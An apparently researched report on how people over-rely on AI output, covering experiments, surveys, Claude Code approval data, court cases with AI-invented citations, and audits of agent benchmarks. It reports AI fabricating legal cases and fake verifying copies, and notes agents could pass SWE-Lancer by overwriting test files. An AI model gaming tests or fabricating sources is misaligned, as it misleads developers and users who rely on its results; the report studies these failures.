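Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answer was that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil about 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, or roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The team hadn't added the contradictions deliberately, so the three questions may also have differed from the other nine in other ways.

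Most people accepted the wrong answer even with the contradiction in front of them. Inconsistency between runs is even harder to notice, because a customer who asks a question once doesn't see that another run would have given a different answer.

### Citations that nobody opens

Links can help people check an answer, but 189 of the 308 participants in the 2025 experiment never opened one. When Theta was wrong, accuracy depended on what people did with the links:

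| Links | Correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|
| None provided | 19.5% |
| Provided but not opened | 24.2% |
| At least one opened | 37.0% |

Opening a link may not have caused the whole improvement, since people who choose to check may be more careful in other ways. Participants spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. Of those who opened a link on a question that Theta got wrong, 63% still gave the wrong answer.

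Links can also reassure people who don't read them. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised participants' average confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. Some participants wrote that an answer seemed more credible simply because it had sources. In the 2024 study, people reported using the linked sources for 64% to 72% of their answers but opened a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant explained that they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

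Links still helped overall in the 2025 experiment, but the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A product with poor citations could do more harm. A lawyer who saw Westlaw's link to *Robers* but didn't read the case might have trusted the answer more, even though the case contradicted it. Kim and colleagues warn that bad links might increase trust in wrong answers, though they didn't test this.

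When the evidence is next to the answer, people don't have to open anything to see it. *Human-AI Complementarity* tested several forms of assistance in a fact-checking experiment.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that when people saw only the evidence the AI had gathered, and not its verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the AI had judged correctly and didn't fall on claims it had misjudged. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared source passages with model-written explanations. Both helped people check answers faster, but those who saw the explanations missed more errors.

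In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some participants with high trust in chatbots fact-checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. Participants also agreed more often with a warm-toned chatbot, specifically when it was wrong.

### When people can decline to answer

Yes-or-no questions force people to choose an answer, but real users can say they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 participants that option across five experiments. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose a model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

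In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, access to AI cut the rate of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76.

In the third study, financial incentives helped a little. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. Among those with access to AI, the incentives reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised correct answers from 11% to 16%. But they still declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people with the same incentives and no AI. Advice that appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, also made people less likely to decline.

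These are the largest and best-designed of the 2026 experiments, with random assignment, a replication and four plans registered in advance. But because the AI was almost always wrong, they can't show whether people can tell good advice from bad.

In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) had 1,372 participants solve reasoning puzzles with the option of consulting a chatbot, and randomly varied whether its answers were right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people who opened the chat in the first experiment followed over 90% of right answers and about 80% of wrong ones. Participants' accuracy was about 46% without AI, 71% when the AI was right and 31% when it was wrong. Payments and feedback in a later experiment didn't eliminate the pattern.

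Following the chatbot could have been reasonable. People's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when it was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, so at those rates it would raise average accuracy if it were right more than about 38% of the time. People would still do worse on the questions it got wrong, some of which they would have solved alone.

### From error rate to harm

Over-reliance determines how much of a product's error rate reaches the real world:

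errors acted on = error rate × over-reliance rate

| Product | Error rate | Wrong answers accepted | Outputs that cause a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Better version, no checking | 4% | 100% | 4% |
| Slightly better version, little checking | 6% | 90% | 5.4% |
| Original version, easier to check | 10% | 20% | 2% |

Cutting the error rate from 10% to 4% removes 60% of the mistakes. But if users used to catch half the mistakes and now stop checking, wrong actions fall by only 20%, from 5% to 4%. A smaller improvement, to 6%, could leave users worse off. Since users might act on every wrong answer, the company can be sure of an improvement only if the new error rate is below 5%, the old rate of wrong actions. In this example, making the original version easier to check would do more good than making it more accurate.

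The formula gives a rate per output. If people use the better version twice as often, total wrong actions rise from 5 in 100 uses to 8 in 200, although each use is safer.

### Do people check less as a system improves?

The most direct evidence comes from *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment in which Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications. Some recruiters received recommendations from an algorithm, and Dell'Acqua randomly varied its quality. Recruiters with the better algorithm assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse one, who spent more time on each application and were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically.

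Checking less can also be a sensible response to a better product. Suppose each minute of checking catches half of the remaining errors, and a worker stops when the chance of a remaining error is down to 1%:

| Error rate before checking | Minutes of checking | Error rate after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3 | 1% |
| 4% | 2 | 1% |
| 2% | 1 | 1% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |

Until the product's own error rate falls below 1%, greater accuracy saves the worker time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through. A mathematical model in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) predicts the same. It also predicts that making outputs easier to verify, for example by providing sources or tests, would save time and let fewer errors through. Both predictions assume that workers know the true error rate. Workers who underestimate it would stop checking too early.

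Rare errors are also harder to spot. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that data labelers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of cases. If the same applies to AI output, even someone who checks every answer could miss a larger share of the errors as the product improves and errors become rarer.

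In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), several users of coding agents reported checking later tasks more closely after a failure, but this extra care appeared to fade quickly.

Not everyone defers to an accurate system. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher described an experiment in which people sometimes overrode an AI that rated a statement 95% likely to be true. Some acted as if their own information was better than it was, and others gave the AI too little weight. So even when a system becomes more accurate, some users can still rely on it too much while others in the same group rely on it too little.

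Dell'Acqua's experiment shows that a better system can lead people to put in so much less effort that their decisions get worse. But it tested a recommendation algorithm in one kind of job, so it doesn't show how much less people would check a chatbot's answers if its error rate dropped from 10% to 4%.

### From the laboratory to a real product

The over-reliance rates from these experiments can't be used directly in the formula. Theta and the fictional medical search engine were wrong half the time, far more often than most companies would tolerate. If people check less as a system improves, the experiments may underestimate over-reliance on a good product. They may also overestimate it, because participants had little to lose. A wrong answer about a film cost them at most 10 cents, while a customer with a large refund at stake has more reason to check.

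The sessions were also short. The 2024 and 2025 experiments by Kim and colleagues took a median of about 20 and 15 minutes, too little time for habits to develop. Participants usually saw one prepared answer per question and couldn't ask a follow-up. They also couldn't learn from the consequences, as the kettle customer does when no refund arrives.

The setting can change how much people check an AI's answers. Before the 2025 online experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. These participants opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the later experiment. The tasks also differed, but people may well check more when a researcher is watching.

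Most studies don't measure each step between seeing an answer and acting on it. All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' main table examine reliance, but only six examine whether people verified the answer and two whether they were sceptical of it. Without measuring those steps, a company can't tell whether its users never suspected an error, suspected one but didn't check, or checked and missed it. Users who never suspect an error need a better warning, while those who check and miss it need clearer evidence.

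## What people do with AI output at work

Researchers who study workplaces usually don't know which AI answers were wrong, so they can't calculate an over-reliance rate as experimenters do. Instead, they can ask people how they use AI, examine the records that products keep, or collect mistakes that became public. This evidence is less precise, but it covers people who have real deadlines and habits and face real consequences.

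### Two-thirds have skipped an evaluation

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating the information.

The 66% includes everyone who didn't answer "never". About 24% answered "rarely", and 42% answered "sometimes" or more often. The figure is a share of people, not outputs, so someone who skipped one evaluation in a thousand counts the same as someone who never evaluates anything. It also leaves out the 27% of employees who never intentionally use AI at work. As a share of all employees, it would be about 48%.

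Many of the same people do sometimes check AI output. In separate questions, about half of employees said they regularly engaged critically with AI, for example by verifying its output before using it.

Fifty-six percent said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, again counting those who answered "rarely". The survey doesn't link these mistakes to particular outputs, so it can't show that people not checking the output caused them. Gillespie and colleagues suspect that people underreported careless use, even though the survey was anonymous, and people also can't report mistakes they never discovered.

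### Relying on a tool without trusting it

The same survey found that only 46% of people were willing to trust AI. This figure and the 66% describe different groups, so together they don't show that many people rely on tools they distrust. The 46% covers all respondents, including those who don't use AI, and each answered questions about one of four subjects: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general.

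In the survey, 53% of employees said they trusted AI at work. If all of them used AI, they would make up about 73% of its users, more than the 66% who had skipped an evaluation. So everyone who skipped one could, in principle, have trusted AI.

In the study, 46% of people were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling, and 19% were neither willing nor unwilling. The University of Melbourne's press release *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes more than half of people as unwilling, which includes the undecided 19%.

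Changes over time are better evidence that trust and use can diverge. In the 17 countries that the team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%.

People may distrust one aspect of AI and depend on another. The survey's definition of trust included sharing personal data as well as relying on output. Someone could refuse to give a chatbot their medical records and still accept its summary of a meeting. About 65% of people were confident in AI's technical ability, such as its accuracy, but 52% considered it safe and ethical.

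Pressure at work probably plays a part too. 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI, and about two in five at least sometimes felt they couldn't complete their work without it. Employees under more strain also reported more careless use, though the correlation was moderate (0.31) and doesn't show which causes which. Someone with 40 emails to answer before lunch might draft them all with AI and check only two, despite having doubts about the drafts.

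### The most common worry among Claude users

People also keep using AI after they have seen it make mistakes. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* is based on interviews that a version of Claude conducted with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025. Claude then sorted the answers by topic.

Unreliability was the most common concern, raised in 26.7% of interviews, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). The interviewer asked whether AI could develop in ways that conflicted with what people valued, so the 26.7% doesn't measure how many people find AI unreliable. People raised 2.3 concerns on average, and for many of those who mentioned unreliability, it wasn't their main concern.

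A second analysis covered everything people said during the interview. Of those interviewed, 37% described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and about four-fifths of that group had encountered the problem themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered it, yet lawyers were also the most likely to report actual benefits to their decision-making.

All the participants were active Claude users. People who had given up on AI because of its errors were probably missing, so the study can't show how often errors drive users away.

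The interviews also suggest that workers may skip checks to keep the time AI saves them. Half of the participants mentioned saving time, but 18% described productivity gains that proved illusory, sometimes because they had to verify so much. One American complained of a permanent "fact-check tax".

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Product records show what people do, which may differ from what they remember or admit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined records from Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to approve all actions automatically.

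Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions chose it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

These users had far more time to form habits than participants in a 20-minute experiment. In a later Anthropic study, Claude Code use averaged 20 hours a week.

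Anthropic favours the explanation that automatic approval rises because users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise could also mean that users become careless as the agent becomes familiar, but careless users would be unlikely to interrupt more often, and interruptions increased too.

However, some of the extra interruptions may replace rejections. A user who approves every step can reject a bad command before it runs. With automatic approval, the same user has to interrupt instead, so interruptions can rise even if the user pays no more attention.

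Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching mistakes. Claude classified 32% of interruptions as users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as users responding to an agent that was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Other users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the mix of reasons was the same at every level of experience, interruptions for context or corrections rose with experience from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%.

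### Careless users or better supervisors?

To choose between the two explanations, researchers would need to know how many mistakes the agent made, as well as how often users interrupted it. Suppose experienced users give the agent harder work, as Anthropic thinks they may, and it makes more mistakes as a result:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with a serious mistake | 4% | 10% |
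| Turns in which the user catches one | 2% | 4% |
| Share of mistakes caught | 50% | 40% |

In this invented example, experienced users step in twice as often but let a larger share of mistakes through. The opposite could equally be true of real users.

Reviewers could find out by examining a random sample of sessions without knowing how experienced each user was. They would record each serious mistake and whether the user caught it before it had consequences. The supervision explanation would look right if experienced users caught at least as large a share of these mistakes as new users did on tasks of similar difficulty. A smaller share would make carelessness more likely.

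Researchers would also need to follow the same people over time. Anthropic's figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to approve actions automatically from the start, rather than becoming so with experience.

The best way to test whether automatic approval lets more mistakes through would be an experiment in the product itself. A company could offer automatic approval to a random half of its new users and compare how many faulty changes each half later had to undo. It would have to limit automatic approval to work where mistakes do little damage.

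Users may also intervene less because the agent needs less help. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic's staff aren't typical users of its tool, but the example shows why a fall in oversight should be interpreted together with task success.

### A brief with six invented cases

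Court filings are among the few places where outsiders can see what happens when someone fails to check AI output. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two lawyers represented a client suing the airline Avianca over a personal injury in a federal court in New York. The airline asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit. The lawyers had trouble finding relevant federal decisions through their limited research subscription, so they used ChatGPT.

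In their response to the airline, the two lawyers cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with invented quotations and citations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written those as well, and they contained more false citations.

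In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Besides the original error, he punished them for failing in their duty to check the filing and for defending the invented cases when challenged.

The lawyers produced what looked like verification, but it came from the tool they were supposed to be checking. Looking up the six cases in an independent legal database would have exposed the problem. Some participants in *The Decision to Verify* made the same mistake when they asked a chatbot to check its own answer.

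Checking that a cited case exists can miss errors in what a filing says about it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose filing contained invented quotations from real decisions. The lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, and the court ordered a payment of $2,500. The lawyer chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. A new court rule quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires verification that the authorities in a filing exist and "are accurately cited".

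AI tools invent more than case law, and people sometimes use them unintentionally. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT made up police testimony. In England, a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent that apparently came from an AI answer in a web search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

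### Why 2,184 cases don't give a rate

Charlotin's database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. It grew by an average of five entries a day, though some may be older decisions that Charlotin added later. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

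These lists show that people still submit invented material in important work, more than three years after *Mata*. They can't show how often, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI or how many errors go unnoticed. Two very different situations could produce the same count:

| AI-assisted filings | Share of faulty filings that reach the database | Filings with invented material |
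|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | All | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | One in ten | 22% |

The database includes a faulty filing only if someone notices the error, the judge discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of the decision. The filings it misses may be more harmful, because an invented case that nobody notices could influence a ruling. In *Mata*, the invented decisions wasted the court's time but didn't mislead the judge.

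The growth of the database is also hard to interpret. More people may be using AI, both carelessly and carefully, and judges and opposing lawyers may have become better at spotting invented cases.

Comparisons between groups have the same problem. The Guardian reported that most of the AI-related errors in British proceedings this year came from people representing themselves, often in employment tribunals. These people may be more likely than lawyers to make such errors because they have less training and less access to legal databases. But they may just use AI for more of their filings.

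Courts are unusual because the opposing side has a reason to check every citation. Nobody has a similar reason to check an invented statistic in a company's marketing plan, so a list of public AI failures in marketing would probably be much shorter, even if the errors were just as common.

### Four measures of checking

A company that runs an AI product can measure checking more directly. Suppose the kettle shop's staff use an assistant that drafts replies to customers, cites the policy page and proposes refunds for approval. The shop could calculate four measures from its records:

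| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Citations opened | Citations opened / citations shown | Whether the person read the page, already knew the rule or checked elsewhere |
| Edits before use | Drafts changed before sending / drafts sent | Whether the edit corrected an error or only changed the tone |
| Approvals without viewing | Actions approved without opening the details / actions approved | Whether people who opened the details read them, and whether the action needed review |
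| Later reversals | Approved actions undone within 30 days / actions approved | Errors that nobody noticed or that nobody could undo |

The size of an edit can also be a misleading measure of its importance. Changing "60 days" to "30 days" prevents a costly mistake, but it counts as a smaller edit than rewriting the greeting, which prevents none. The shop would need to separate edits to facts, amounts and dates from edits to style.

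Approval rates are especially easy to misread. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter about computer security, reports that users approve 93% of an agent's requests for permission. A user who judged every request correctly could have the same rate as one who approved at random, just as Ana and Ben accepted the same number of answers, so we can't conclude from the rate alone that users are careless. Recording whether they opened the details before approving would help, although a programmer might reasonably rely on automated tests instead of reading every change.

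Few reversals can mean that the product rarely makes mistakes or that nobody finds them. A rise in reversals could be good news if staff had started to check more carefully. Some reversals don't involve an error, because customers also change their minds.

To interpret any of these measures, the shop needs to know which outputs were wrong. It could have experienced staff review a random sample of drafts and compare their findings with what the original users did. Suppose the sample contains 1,000 drafts, each with one citation, and 50 of the drafts are wrong. If the users opened 100 citations at random, about five would be in wrong drafts. If 40 were in wrong drafts, the users were choosing well which drafts to check, even though they left 90% of the citations unopened.

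The same review would give the shop an estimate of its own over-reliance rate, based on real work instead of an experiment. If staff sent 20 of the 50 wrong drafts without correcting the error, the rate would be 40%.

### When skipping a check makes sense

A low rate of checking isn't necessarily a problem. A check is worth making when

error rate × share of errors the check catches × cost of a missed error > cost of the check

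Suppose checking a draft takes two minutes, costs the shop $1 in wages, and catches 80% of errors. If one assistant gets 2% of drafts wrong, checking its work saves money only when a missed error would cost more than $62.50. If another gets 10% wrong, the threshold is $12.50. An error that costs $20 to fix would therefore justify checking the less reliable assistant's drafts but not the other's. For a court filing that could lead to a $5,000 fine, checking would be worthwhile with either assistant.

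Users rarely know how often an AI product is wrong, and they may ignore harm to other people. An employee who doesn't check an AI answer saves two minutes, but a customer may miss a refund deadline as a result. The lawyers in *Mata* paid a fine, but their client had to depend on a filing that cited invented cases.

Many agent actions seem to carry low stakes. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies built on Claude, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). The figure is Claude's own estimate, and Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. The low share suggests that users could often let an agent proceed and correct mistakes afterwards.

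The irreversible actions are so rare that an average over all actions barely reflects them. If users viewed every reversible action and none of the irreversible ones, they would still have viewed 99.2% of all actions.

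## Auditing the benchmarks: when the score is wrong

To find out which of its product's outputs were wrong, a company has to ask experienced staff to review a sample. A benchmark is meant to avoid this by giving every task a rule for telling success from failure, but the people who write the rules make mistakes. Researchers can look for these mistakes by reading a sample of runs and comparing their own judgment with the official score.

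### Ninety-two disputed verdicts

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) audited four benchmarks that test how agents use tools. Three experts read the requests, tool calls, database changes and replies in 496 runs. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%).

| Benchmark | How it grades a run | Runs reviewed | Disputed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
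| τ²-Bench (retail) | Code compares databases and searches the agent's messages | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | A model judge looks for expected claims in the answer | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Code compares the tool calls and their results with a key | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | A model judge writes criteria and applies them | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

Neither code judges nor model judges were reliably better. The benchmarks are also hard to compare because each rate comes from a single agent. Kimi-K2.6 attempted the τ²-Bench tasks and MiniMax-M2.7 attempted the rest.

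The clearest mistake is in a flight task, which the paper lists under retail. A customer asks the agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly replies that they cost $708. It also makes all five expected tool calls and leaves the database in the right state. But the grading program searches the agent's messages for "1628", a total that includes reservations the customer is cancelling, so the run fails.

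The opposite error occurred when a customer wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without starting either return. The run passed because the target database was unchanged and the answer key didn't require a return.

On τ²-Bench, the experts overturned eight failures and three passes. Nearly 10% of the verdicts were wrong, but the official score was too low by only five runs, or about 4.5 percentage points, because the opposite errors partly cancelled out. The wrong verdicts still mislead a developer who reads the failed runs to decide what to fix.

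BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, shows how a benchmark score can be wrong. In 50 multi-turn tasks, 25 runs failed, 20 of them because the final state didn't match the answer key. In some of these runs, the agent had left out a required action. In others, the mismatch was a difference in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request.

The experts may have made mistakes too. The review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per run, which is less than four minutes per expert if all three read every run. Anyone can check the flight task, however, by adding $402 and $306.

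### The same test, 19 points apart

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran the full LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks out of 95.

This range mixes variation from the agent and the judge, since either may behave differently on each run. For every task, the grading software prompts a model to write a new list of key points and then check whether the agent's work meets them, so identical work could pass under one list and fail under another. Grading the same transcripts repeatedly would show how much of the variation comes from the judge.

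The 23 scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If every task had the same 69.4% chance of passing on each run, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points. Something that affected many tasks at once, such as a temporarily unavailable tool, may have added to the variation, but 23 runs are too few to be sure.

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, so they have an incentive to find faults in existing ones. In Tool-Veritas, code checks the results first, and a model judge assesses only qualities such as how clearly the agent communicated. Experts agreed with 401 of its 420 verdicts, or 95.5%. This figure isn't directly comparable with those for the other four benchmarks, because the tasks and most of the models were different.

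A benchmark can agree with experts on 95.5% of verdicts and still give a misleading gap between two models. In all 19 disputed verdicts, the benchmark failed a task that the experts would have passed. Six of these were among GPT-4o mini's 70 tasks and none were among Claude Sonnet 4.6's, so Sonnet's lead was 66 tasks to 58 on the benchmark but only 66 to 64 by the experts' judgment.

### Wrong answers in τ-bench

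*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had found similar errors in the original τ-bench after a manual review of every airline and retail task. The answer key for one retail task required the agent to exchange an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbids. The key for one airline task required a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows a certificate only after the agent changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted neither.

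Many of the customer's instructions were also too vague. In one, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the answer key accepts only one. Cuadron and colleagues found missing details in 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones.

They estimate that wrong answer keys limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. The 70% limit implies that about 15 of the 50 airline tasks were impossible to pass. Princeton University lists 24 airline tasks as faulty, so agents could presumably still pass some of those.

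The errors affected the ranking as well as the scores. These are average airline results over three runs:

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first, possibly because it followed the written policy more closely than the other models did and so had failed more often when the answer key contradicted the policy. The revised tasks may also be easier, because Cuadron and colleagues added detail to the instructions.

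In March 2026, the maintainers released more than 75 fixes to airline, retail and banking tasks, based on this analysis. According to the code page for *τ²-Bench*, they removed incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions, fixed impossible constraints and added missing fallback behaviour for when a customer can't have what they first ask for. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't say whether they audited the corrected version, so their 11 disputed verdicts may include errors already fixed.

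Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents on command-line work, had similar problems and revised 28 tasks in May. Scores rose most on tasks that agents had failed because outside software had changed, the computing resources were unsuitable or the instructions were wrong. After the revision, agents had solved every task at least once. If every strong agent fails a task, developers should check the task before concluding that it is beyond current AI.

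### Passing without doing the work

Some benchmark errors make agents look better than they are. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that did nothing. It passed 6% of τ-bench's retail tasks and 38% of its airline tasks, where GPT-4o had scored 35.2%.

The do-nothing agent passed the tasks in which a customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, because the database stays unchanged whether an agent refuses the customer or ignores them.

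Zhu and colleagues give two conditions for a sound test. The first is task validity, which means an agent can pass a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The refusal tasks don't meet this condition, because an agent can pass them without knowing any of the airline's rules. The second is outcome validity, which means a passing grade shows that the agent completed the task. The flight task lacks this, because the agent did what the customer asked and was still graded as failing.

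"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" assessed ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity (whether solving a task requires the skill being tested), and seven had problems with outcome validity (whether the score shows that the task was solved). In SWE-Lancer, a set of programming tasks, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, websites had changed since the developers wrote the tests. This broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points.

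Agents can also receive the answers by accident, as some did with GAIA. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard dropped one type of agent in December 2025 because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

Running a do-nothing agent before release takes almost no effort and would expose many of these problems. Developers could also report refusals separately from tasks that require action, so that success on one doesn't hide failure on the other.

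### How a wrong key distorts other measures

A wrong key affects consistency and calibration as well as accuracy, and it can make an agent look more consistent than it is. Suppose an agent always states 90% confidence, and a tester runs it many times on each of three tasks. The consistency scores use the formula from the Princeton study:

| Task | Runs that really succeed | Runs marked as passes | Real consistency | Measured consistency | Measured gap between confidence and success |
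|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | 80% | 80% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 10 points |
| Key requires a wrong total | 80% | 0% | 0.36 | 1 | 90 points |
| Customer has two cards, key accepts one | 100% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 40 points |

When the answer key requires a wrong total, every run fails, so an agent that succeeds only some of the time appears perfectly consistent. When the customer's instruction is vague, an agent that picks between the two cards at random always does what the customer asked but gets the worst possible consistency score. In both cases the agent looks badly overconfident, although its real success rate is within ten points of its stated confidence. A developer who trusted these figures might train the agent to be less confident in its correct answers.

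Results for the τ-bench airline tasks fit this pattern. Princeton University lists 13 agents tested on all 50 original tasks, and their average accuracy is 44% and average calibration score 0.54. For the 26 tasks without known faults, it lists 13 results, with an average accuracy of 62% and an average calibration score of 0.68. Average outcome consistency, calculated with the old formula, is 0.52 on both lists, possibly because faulty tasks raised some agents' consistency and lowered others'. The comparison isn't exact, since Princeton removed the faulty tasks instead of correcting them, and those tasks may also have been harder.

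### Sampling error

Even with perfect keys, a benchmark contains only some of the tasks that its developers could have written, and a different set would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how large this difference typically is. If an agent attempts n tasks once each and passes a share p of them, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 50% on 97 tasks, the standard error is √(0.25/97), or about 5 percentage points. If developers drew many sets of 97 tasks from the same source, about 95% of the scores would fall within two standard errors, or 10 points, of the agent's true success rate.

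The top three models on τ-Banking in December scored 51.3%, 50.7% and 50.5%. With five attempts at each task, those scores correspond to 249, 246 and 245 successes out of 485. First and third place differ by only four successes, which is far too few to rank the models.

The *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard has the same problem. Its top six entries scored between 52% and 56% in a single run of 50 tasks. Each task is worth two points and the standard error is about seven points, so the ranking could easily change with a different set of tasks.

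The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of those the benchmark is meant to represent. Developers usually choose or write tasks for reasons such as difficulty or convenience, so a score can be further from the truth than the standard error suggests.

### Why more runs can't replace more tasks

Running the same tasks again reduces only part of the sampling error. It averages out the variation between runs of the same task, but not the variation between tasks:

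standard error = √((variance between tasks + variance between runs / runs per task) / number of tasks)

Suppose an agent scores 50%, with a variance of 0.15 between tasks and 0.10 between runs:

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 1 | 97 | 5.1 points |
| 97 | 5 | 485 | 4.2 points |
| 97 | 100 | 9,700 | 3.9 points |
| 485 | 1 | 485 | 2.3 points |

Even running each task 100 times gives a less precise score than running five times as many tasks once. If too many of the 97 tasks happen to involve lost wallets, repeating them doesn't correct the imbalance. Testers still need repeated runs to measure consistency.

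*VitaBench* (2025), a benchmark from the Chinese company Meituan, ran tasks 32 times and reports that the average of four runs had 77.5% less squared error than a single run. This figure can mislead because it measures error against the average of all 32 runs on the same tasks. It therefore covers only variation between runs, not how much the score would change with different tasks. Any benchmark would give nearly the same figure, because averaging four runs out of 32 mathematically reduces this kind of error by about 77%.

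### Comparing agents task by task

Two agents that attempt the same tasks face the same easy and hard ones, so testers can compare them more precisely by looking at each task in turn. Suppose agent A passes 55 of 100 tasks and agent B passes 45. The same averages could come from very different results:

| | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Both fail | Chance of such an uneven split if the agents are equally good |
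|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents usually agree | 43 | 12 | 2 | 43 | 1.3% |
| Agents often disagree | 25 | 30 | 20 | 25 | 20% |

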